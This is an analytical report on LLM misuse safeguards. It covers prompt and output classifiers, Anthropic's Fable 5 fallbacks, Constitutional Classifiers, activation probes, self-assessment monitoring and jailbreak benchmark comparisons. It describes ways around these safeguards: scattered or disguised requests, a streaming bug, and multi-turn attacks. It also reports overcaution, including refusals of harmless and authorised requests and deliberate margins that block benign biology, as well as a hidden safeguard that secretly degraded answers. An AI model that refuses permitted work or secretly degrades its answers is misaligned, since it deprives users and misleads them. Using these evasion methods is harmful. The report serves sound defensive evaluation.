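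Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained attack-like vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that refusals depend much more on wording than on intent. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because a request that mentions an exploit is also more likely to ask for something an attacker could use. But giving context so little weight is hard to justify, since the pattern held even when students said which side they were on.

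Stating that a task was authorised seemed to make models more likely to refuse it. When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from prompts that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models treat such a statement as confirmation that the task is dangerous. The 21.8% is oddly low for prompts that had already been refused. If it comes from running them again unchanged, the models answered most of them on the second try, and a refused defender could often get help by repeating the question.

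Campbell also argues that attackers face no equivalent constraint, which is an overstatement because an attacker who uses the same model will get the same refusals. But a defender in the middle of an incident may not have the time an attacker has to reword a request or find another model.

### Dialects, languages and social groups

Comparable data on other groups of users are scarce. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless tasks when prompted to take on the persona of someone from a particular social group. Qwen1.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, refused 17.27% of the time when rating how offensive a text was, 11.86% when rating politeness, and 0.15% when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Refusals fell in later Qwen and Llama models but rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2. A newer model may therefore refuse more, so an operator has to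 test each one. The study gave the personas to the models rather than to users, so the results don't show how often real members of those groups are refused.

The nearest evidence on dialects comes from social media moderation. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A guard model trained on similar labels could learn the same bias.

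In languages other than English, guard models often miss harmful requests, while perplexity filters tend to block harmless ones.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case in biology and medicine is a filter whose makers chose to block harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competitor. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

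The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive techniques in general, and the biology and chemistry classifiers covered most requests on those subjects. Anthropic said it went this far because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the company's Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Without special training for the task, they outperformed models built for work on proteins.

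Users soon complained. The Understanding AI article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable 5 launched, though the model answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This includes requests that the company meant to block, so it isn't a false positive rate. The rate per request may also be lower, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 and the classifiers fired on them independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of requests. For biologists, the rate could be much higher than the average over all users. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the total could still be under 5%.

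Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. With a wide margin, fewer harmful requests get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only partly works may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay general access by weeks or months.

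Anthropic then made its cybersecurity classifiers stricter after a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Those results suggest that the new classifier added false alarms but little direct protection.

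### What changed after the launch

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, described harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. If the new version still catches what it should, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later.

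Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic doesn't count all of these blocks as mistakes. Its system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If the classifier sends a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question to Opus, it has worked as intended, though this would be a false positive under the usual definition because the request was harmless. A company can therefore report fewer false positives while researchers in a restricted field notice no change.

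Policy changes can also reduce the number of interventions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities, which had previously been blocked. Requests for exploit writing and penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to Opus. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

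The most recent version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

These reductions are all relative and measure different things, so multiplying them would be meaningless. They also don't show how many requests are still blocked. An 85% cut leaves six blocked requests in every 100 if the classifier used to block 40, and fewer than one if it used to block four.

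Anthropic's benchmark results measure lost work more directly, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though an Opus model took over the tasks that Fable's classifiers flagged. On a test of scientific research tasks, *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, a gap smaller than the standard error Anthropic reported for the same test in September. Neither test resembles ordinary traffic, but both are closer to professional work than a list of borderline questions is.

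### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

With a fallback to a weaker model, each false alarm does less harm. Someone who asks about a blood test will probably get a good answer from Opus instead of a refusal. An operator can therefore use a stricter filter, and Anthropic relied on this when it blocked nearly all biology. Specialists benefit least because they may need abilities that the weaker model lacks. The weaker model must also be both useful and safe enough to answer the flagged requests, and a company with only one model has no such fallback.

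Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a classifier moves a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user switches back. The classifier may then fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

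Anthropic charges for a request that a biology classifier blocks before the model writes anything, but not for a cybersecurity block at the same stage. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that it charges only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. A user blocked by mistake in biology still pays for that request, and pays separately for the answer from Opus.

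Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in September that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### Telling the user

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, hidden from users, that made answers worse when a request seemed to be aimed at developing advanced language models. Critics worried that academics would mismeasure the model's abilities, and that no one could tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and one of the harshest critics, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they seemed "quite sensitive". He called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

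Anthropic gave a reason for keeping safeguards hidden in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard because they can learn from each block what to change, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives.

Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard the day after launch, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus. The company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visible blocks are probably still better, even with more false positives, because users who know about a block can rephrase the question or use another model, whereas they may act on a degraded answer if they don't know it is degraded.

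### Appeals

When users can see that a filter has blocked them, they can contest the decision. Anthropic invites users to report mistakes through a feedback button and uses the reports to improve later classifiers. This helps future users more than the person who was blocked, whose main option is to edit the message and try again. Making retries easy for honest users also gives attackers more chances to get past the filter.

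Human review of individual blocks would be slow and expensive at a high false positive rate. In the example of a million requests, suppose one in ten of the 10,000 wrongly blocked users appeals and each appeal takes five minutes to review. Reviewers would need about 83 hours, compared with about four at a false positive rate of 0.05%. They would also have to read the conversations, and might be no better than the filter at telling why someone wants to know how burglars open a lock.

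### Verified access for professionals

Verifying users gives the operator evidence that the prompt can't provide. Suppose that one in 1,000 virology requests from unknown users is harmful, but only one in a million from vetted laboratories. If an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 95, it raises them to about 1 to 11 for the unknown user and 1 to 10,500 for the laboratory. The operator can reasonably block the unknown user's request and answer the laboratory's, even if the two are identical. A claim of authorisation in the prompt doesn't provide this evidence, since anyone can type it. Campbell likewise recommends that the surrounding system signal authorisation to the model.

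Getting verified can take a long time. At launch in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme within weeks. It announced the first participants on 27 August, 11 weeks after launch, and other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. In September, only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme and security teams through another.

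Vetting also favours people with an established employer, so student teams like those in the cyber-defence competition and researchers working alone may find it harder to qualify. A verified account is worth stealing, so the operator still has to watch how people use it.

That monitoring reduces users' privacy. From the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log all staff access to the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. A hospital or law firm might still be unable to accept those terms.

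In September, Anthropic announced an alternative for large customers that keeps the data in storage the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. But Anthropic also uses stored conversations to find and correct false positives, so customers who keep their data private may have to report wrongful blocks themselves if they want the classifiers to improve.

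## What does checking the model's answer add?

An output moderator checks the main model's answer rather than the prompt, so it has nothing to block if the model refused. However, the operator still pays to generate the answers that are blocked, and if the moderator checks the complete answer, the user waits longer for the first word.

### Why answers are easier to judge

An attacker can hide a request in a cipher, a rare language or a story, but the answer usually has to be plain enough to use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) makes this argument for ResponseGuard, a guard model that checks answers. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning helped guard models judge prompts but not answers, where the evidence of harm is usually in the text itself. ResponseGuard therefore reads the request and the answer in one pass and outputs a single probability of harm.

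Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much an output check adds to a prompt filter, using a sample of attack prompts that paid testers had written against an Anthropic model. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts got a harmful answer. A prompt filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output check cut it to 0.5%, so the output check stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the filter had missed. Even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because testers had often reworded a question until it asked for something milder.

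An answer still doesn't reveal who will use it, so an output check can't tell the locksmith from the burglar either.

### Checking before, during or after delivery

The simplest design holds the answer until it is complete, checks it once, and then shows or replaces it. At 60 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes five seconds to write. The check can take a small fraction of a second, so nearly all the added wait comes from holding the answer instead of showing it word by word.

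A streaming guard checks the answer while the model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that works token by token:

1. The service sends the user's prompt to the main model and the guard at the same time.
2. The guard labels the prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and the service decides whether to continue.
3. The main model starts its answer, and the service passes each new token to the guard immediately.
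4. The guard labels each token in the same three ways, and the service can stop the answer at any point.

Efficient streaming guards check the answer after every token, but they store their intermediate results and so process each token only once. For a 60-token prompt and a 300-token answer, they process 360 tokens in total. A guard that started from the beginning at each check would process about 63,000.

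*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a guard that checks each sentence as soon as the model finishes it, while the model writes the next one. The service releases only sentences that pass. A sentence carries more meaning than a fragment, and a 300-token answer might need 15 checks instead of the 300 needed to check every token.

The third design shows the answer immediately and reviews it later. The reviewer can be a slower, stronger model, and it can also look at the user's other conversations.

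The table compares these designs for a 300-token answer with 20-token sentences.

| Design | Wait for the first word | Harmful text the user sees if the guard catches it | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer held back | About 5 seconds | None | User gets a refusal |
| Sentence by sentence | About a third of a second | Any earlier sentences that passed | Answer stops partway |
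| Token by token | Almost none | Everything before the alarm | Answer stops partway |
| Review after delivery | None | All of it | Reviewer wastes time |

Checking an answer as it streams works only if the service stops sending text promptly after an alarm. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output check raised an alarm. One tester seemed to have completely defeated the defence until the researchers traced the reported result to this error.

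### Judging an unfinished answer

A streaming guard checks an answer while the model is still writing it, so it can't use later context. If a user asks how to recognise phishing and the model starts by quoting a typical phishing email, the unfinished answer looks like help for a scammer. Stopping it there would block a useful answer, but waiting for more context in such cases may release real phishing text. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this lack of later context makes streaming guards block too much sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable against jailbreaks.

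Training can help guards judge unfinished answers. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), some products gave unfinished answers to guards trained only on complete ones. The paper's own guard was trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label for each token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can act before the harmful part arrives. On a streaming test, this guard stopped more answers in time and missed fewer harmful ones than a comparable guard that looks for the point where harm begins. But forecasting involves some of the same guesswork that makes prompts hard to judge.

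Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, the guard would interrupt about 3% of harmless 300-token answers. Guards can reduce false alarms by considering several tokens together. *PGuard* found that guards that model how risk develops from one position to the next detect harmful answers better than guards that judge each position separately.

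Published attack success rates can make streaming guards look better than they are. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as stopped if the guard raises an alarm at any point, even in the last sentence, when the user already has most of the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

### Training classifiers from written rules

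The fullest public account of output moderation at a large company is of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These originally checked both prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry.

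Sharma and colleagues used the rules to produce training examples:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
2. The researchers have models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model invents further attacks, including long ones and ones that take several messages.
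4. The researchers add large collections of harmless requests and answers from contractors.

They then trained language models on these examples to act as classifiers. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would learn to block chemistry in general.

The first generation had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The output classifier saw only the answer, so an attacker could try to get the model to reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

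The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. During training, its prediction at a given token was

(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far,

where ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The first term makes early learning stable, because every token contributes. The second matches how the system works in use: once a high score has stopped the answer, a lower score later can't restart it.

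### How well the first generation worked

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The testers had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

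The most successful reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include many of the terms on the marking list. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores imply.

But the classifiers in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have deployed them. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The well-known low figures for added refusals and computation come from this version, which covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and increased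 computation by 23.7%.

The human testers never attacked this improved version, so the headline results come from different systems. The thousands of hours of testing were on classifiers that refused 44% of traffic, while the 0.38-point figure comes from different classifiers that covered a narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

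### Reading the prompt and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around the first generation of classifiers. In the first, an attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them together. In the second, the model disguises its answer, for example with metaphors or innocent names for sensitive materials, so that the output classifier can't recognise it as harmful without seeing the prompt.

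These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A jailbreak that lowers accuracy this much is less useful for making a weapon, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that lower it less.

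The second generation uses an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks each part of the answer along with everything before it. A harmless-looking name in the answer becomes suspicious if the prompt asked for substitutions. A request scattered across the prompt also becomes easier to detect once the model starts combining the pieces in its answer.

Anthropic again paid testers, this time to seek answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the answers.

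### A cascade with a probe

To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier checked everything, and a larger one checked only the roughly 10% of exchanges that the small one found suspicious. The small one cost a third as much per exchange. With the larger classifier's cost per exchange as one unit, the cascade therefore costs

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first check accounts for 77% of the total. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, although newer models and better engineering provided more of that saving than the second stage did.

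The first check required the most computation, so the next version replaced it with a linear probe. As the main model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

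Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token couldn't raise an alarm. They also gave more weight to tokens with high average scores:

weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens),

where z_t is the average score at token t and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. If three tokens have average scores of −4, −3 and 2, the third gets 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless, with almost no penalty. If the whole exchange is harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

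On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, the probe let through about 1.4% and did nearly as well as the larger classifier, though it also flagged more harmless science. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their scores on attacks were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers. The finished system uses this combination:

1. The probe checks every exchange as the model writes.
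2. If its score passes a threshold, the service runs the separate classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The final score is 0.55 × the probe's raw score + 0.45 × the classifier's.
4. If the final score is too high, the service blocks the exchange.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 blocks. A probe this sensitive would be unusable if it blocked exchanges itself, but it has to be sensitive because the second classifier never checks an attack the probe misses.

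### The two generations side by side

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own reconstruction of the first generation.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
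| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The reduction relative to the first generation is about 29-fold. If the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, the newest system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate, since the systems protected different models.

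Refusals fell by less than the paper's summary implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. But their own reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less.

The evidence for better protection is encouraging but thin. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system in about 198,000 queries. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. However, testers of the last two systems had higher rewards and could see sample questions with marking lists, which should have made their work easier. Testers found no universal jailbreak against the newest system. Experts outside the paid programme found some against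 the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic introduced the newer system in early 2026, according to Understanding AI. A low refusal rate in one trial depends on the system's rules and thresholds as well as its design. Fable 5's users found this when Anthropic chose much wider rules that summer.

### Can a model check its own answers?

A simpler alternative is to ask the main model whether the conversation it just had was harmful. It is probably the most capable model available, and capability helps in judging harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that specialised commercial safety filters did poorly, while general models did relatively well when simply asked for a judgement.

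O'Shei (2026) objects, in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a jailbreak that got the model to answer may also get it to approve its own answer. A small separate guard is worse at understanding the exchange, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it.

How much it helps to ask the model to check its own answer probably depends on why the jailbreak worked. If the model detected the harm but complied because of a role-play, it may correctly identify the answer as harmful when asked a neutral question outside the role-play. The check is unlikely to help if the model never detected the harm.

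Separate guards can also share blind spots, particularly if they were trained on the same examples. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the scores of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of a classifier and a probe inside the main model. Using a second model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, and a check that uses the main model's internals can still add new information.

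### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-check that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment.

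At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that both models miss doesn't lower them.

The check takes little extra compute because the main model has already processed the conversation. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the conversation again for each new token. Self-assessment continues from this cache, so the model only has to process the short instruction and write the verdict.

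Suppose the instruction and verdict for a self-check together take 40 tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the alternative is an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads the whole conversation. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the self-check uses 2,800 units. The guard uses 2,880 for a 360-token conversation and 160,000 for a 20,000-token one. The self-check therefore saves compute mainly in long conversations, and it saves less if the guard keeps its own cache between messages.

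Self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing on real traffic and generates about ten tokens, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* contrasts this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which matches the figure for the 2025 classifiers. The 2026 probe and classifier probably add no more computing than self-assessment, but they cover a much narrower range of harms.

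凤凰网 also describes the training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The researchers trained Claude only on the assessment, not the conversation before it, so that it wouldn't learn to produce the harmful material. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that were correctly formatted and gave the right verdict, category and level of urgency.

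The share of harmful conversations detected at a 1% false positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest. Detection also held up when the researchers removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from training and then tested Claude on them, which suggests that it relied on a general understanding of harm.

### Finding misuse afterwards

Self-assessment flags conversations that may be harmful but doesn't block them. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring alongside Anthropic's real-time safeguards. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block attacks would have lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A hidden flag also doesn't give attackers the feedback that a visible block would, which they could use to try again.

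A 1% false positive rate would also be far too high for blocking, since nearly all the blocked conversations would be harmless. The rate is more manageable in later review, which can combine evidence from several conversations. Every night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. Suppose an account is reviewed if at least three of its ten conversations are flagged. If false flags were independent, about one in 9,000 harmless accounts would be reviewed, while an account with ten harmful conversations almost always would be. But false flags cluster, so a security researcher's account would reach three much more often.

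Even so, reviewers may spend most of their time on legitimate work. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar review of AI agents on the company's internal systems. Of 610 flagged sessions, reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as authorised work, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. They were uncertain about the remaining 28.

Review across conversations can find misuse that no check on a single answer would catch. Abdullahi cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents (*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns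 across them. Self-assessment has also flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

In such cases, closing an account prevents later harm because the scheme needs many more answers. Closing the account would come too late if a single answer contained everything an attacker needed to make a weapon. The 100,000 violations also show how many can occur before anyone acts.

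Later review also depends on records. A setting meant for internal use once turned off the blocking and logging of Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company could check for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

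## What do direct comparisons of the three approaches show?

Most published results for safeguards come from their designers, who chose the attacks, target models and judges. Three studies instead tested many safeguards under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues compared prompt filters, smoothing and output moderation on two models. Waibl and colleagues compared prompt and answer checks in a benchmark called BELLS-O, which also records their speed and price. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten attacks on systems that filter both the model's input and its output. Only Wang and colleagues included smoothing, so there is little evidence on how it compares with the other two approaches.

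### Nine attacks on two models

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 3-8B with nine methods, including handwritten jailbreaks, GCG suffixes, persuasive prompts written by another model, requests split into pieces, requests in Bengali, and two attacks that spread the harm over several messages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They repeated the tests on Vicuna-13B, an older model that refuses much less. The table shows the unweighted average success rate across the attacks.

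| Safeguard | What it checks | Llama 3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 23.9% | 57.0% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 30.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard | Answer | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard | Answer | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% |
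| GuardReasoner | Answer | 14.1% | 19.2% |

The averages for Llama 3 make the better guards look weaker than they were on most attacks. X-Teaming, an attack that uses several AI agents to plan and revise a conversation, succeeded at least 85% of the time against every set-up in the table, which adds about ten points to each average. On the other eight attacks, the undefended model gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time. GuardReasoner cut this to 3.7% when it checked prompts, WildGuard to 4.1%, and Llama Guard only to 14.2%.

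### Why SmoothLLM seems to make Llama 3 less safe

SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 23.7% to 30.3%. The whole increase comes from ActorAttack, a set of 600 attacks that spread the harm over several messages, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. SmoothLLM barely changed the average on the other eight attacks, which was 23.8% without it and 23.0% with it.

The 89.3% success rate for ActorAttack against SmoothLLM may be a recording error, since changing a few letters seems unlikely to make an attack four times as effective. Wang and colleagues report both the share of attacks that get past each safeguard (the pass rate) and the share that succeed, which is usually lower for a defence like SmoothLLM. With handwritten jailbreaks, for example, 26.1% got past SmoothLLM and 11.5% succeeded. With ActorAttack, both figures are 89.3%, and on Vicuna both are 87.7%.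 The researchers probably entered the pass rate in both places.

SmoothLLM cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna, excluding ActorAttack, from 67.1% to 49.4%. As in the original SmoothLLM tests, it worked best against GCG, whose success rate fell from 89% to 14%. It also cut the success rate of split requests from 78% to 41%.

The Vicuna results also have oddities. TAP, the attack that uses another model to write persuasive prompts, succeeded 53% of the time with no defence, 84% with SmoothLLM and 83% with the perplexity filter. The filter can't have caused the increase to 83%, because it let every TAP prompt through. TAP writes new prompts for each system it attacks, so its results may vary a lot from run to run. The nine published rates for undefended Vicuna average 62.3%, but the published average is 64.9%, so at least one number in that row is wrong.

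The comparison is weak evidence about smoothing as a whole because it covers only one setting of SmoothLLM, with 10% of characters swapped. It also leaves out semantic smoothing and disrupt-and-rectify, which did much better than SmoothLLM against readable attacks in their designers' tests.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Wang and colleagues also measured delay, extra memory and false positives, and combined everything into one ranking of 13 set-ups. The ranking uses five measures: attack success, the share of attacks that get past the safeguard, added delay, added memory, and the false positive rate on 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench. On each measure, a safeguard's score is

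(worst value − its own value) / (worst value − best value),

so the best safeguard scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The final score is the plain average of the five.

Prompt Guard came first with a score of 0.83. GuardReasoner, when checking prompts, came last with 0.51, although it had the lowest attack success rate. It was slow and needed the most memory, and speed and memory use make up two fifths of the score. The next table shows the ranks recalculated from the published scores with different weights.

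| Safeguard | All five measures | Attack success and false positives only | Delay and memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Llama Guard on answers | 2nd | 7th (tied) | 7th |
| WildGuard on answers | 4th | 2nd | 11th |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 11th | 1st | 13th |
| SmoothLLM | 12th | 13th | 2nd |

An operator with plenty of hardware and users who tolerate delays could reasonably choose the safeguard that ranked 11th. SmoothLLM does well on delay and memory, but neither measure includes the computing needed to generate its extra answers.

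The scores also depend on the worst safeguard's result. SmoothLLM's doubtful 30.3% sets the bottom of the scale for attack success, so Llama Guard, applied to answers, scores 0.46 for lowering average attack success by 1.2 points. If ActorAttack had succeeded as often with SmoothLLM as without it, Llama Guard's score would be about 0.13, and it would drop from second place to fourth.

Third place went to a version of SelfDefend, which several of the same researchers designed.

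### Specialised guards and general models

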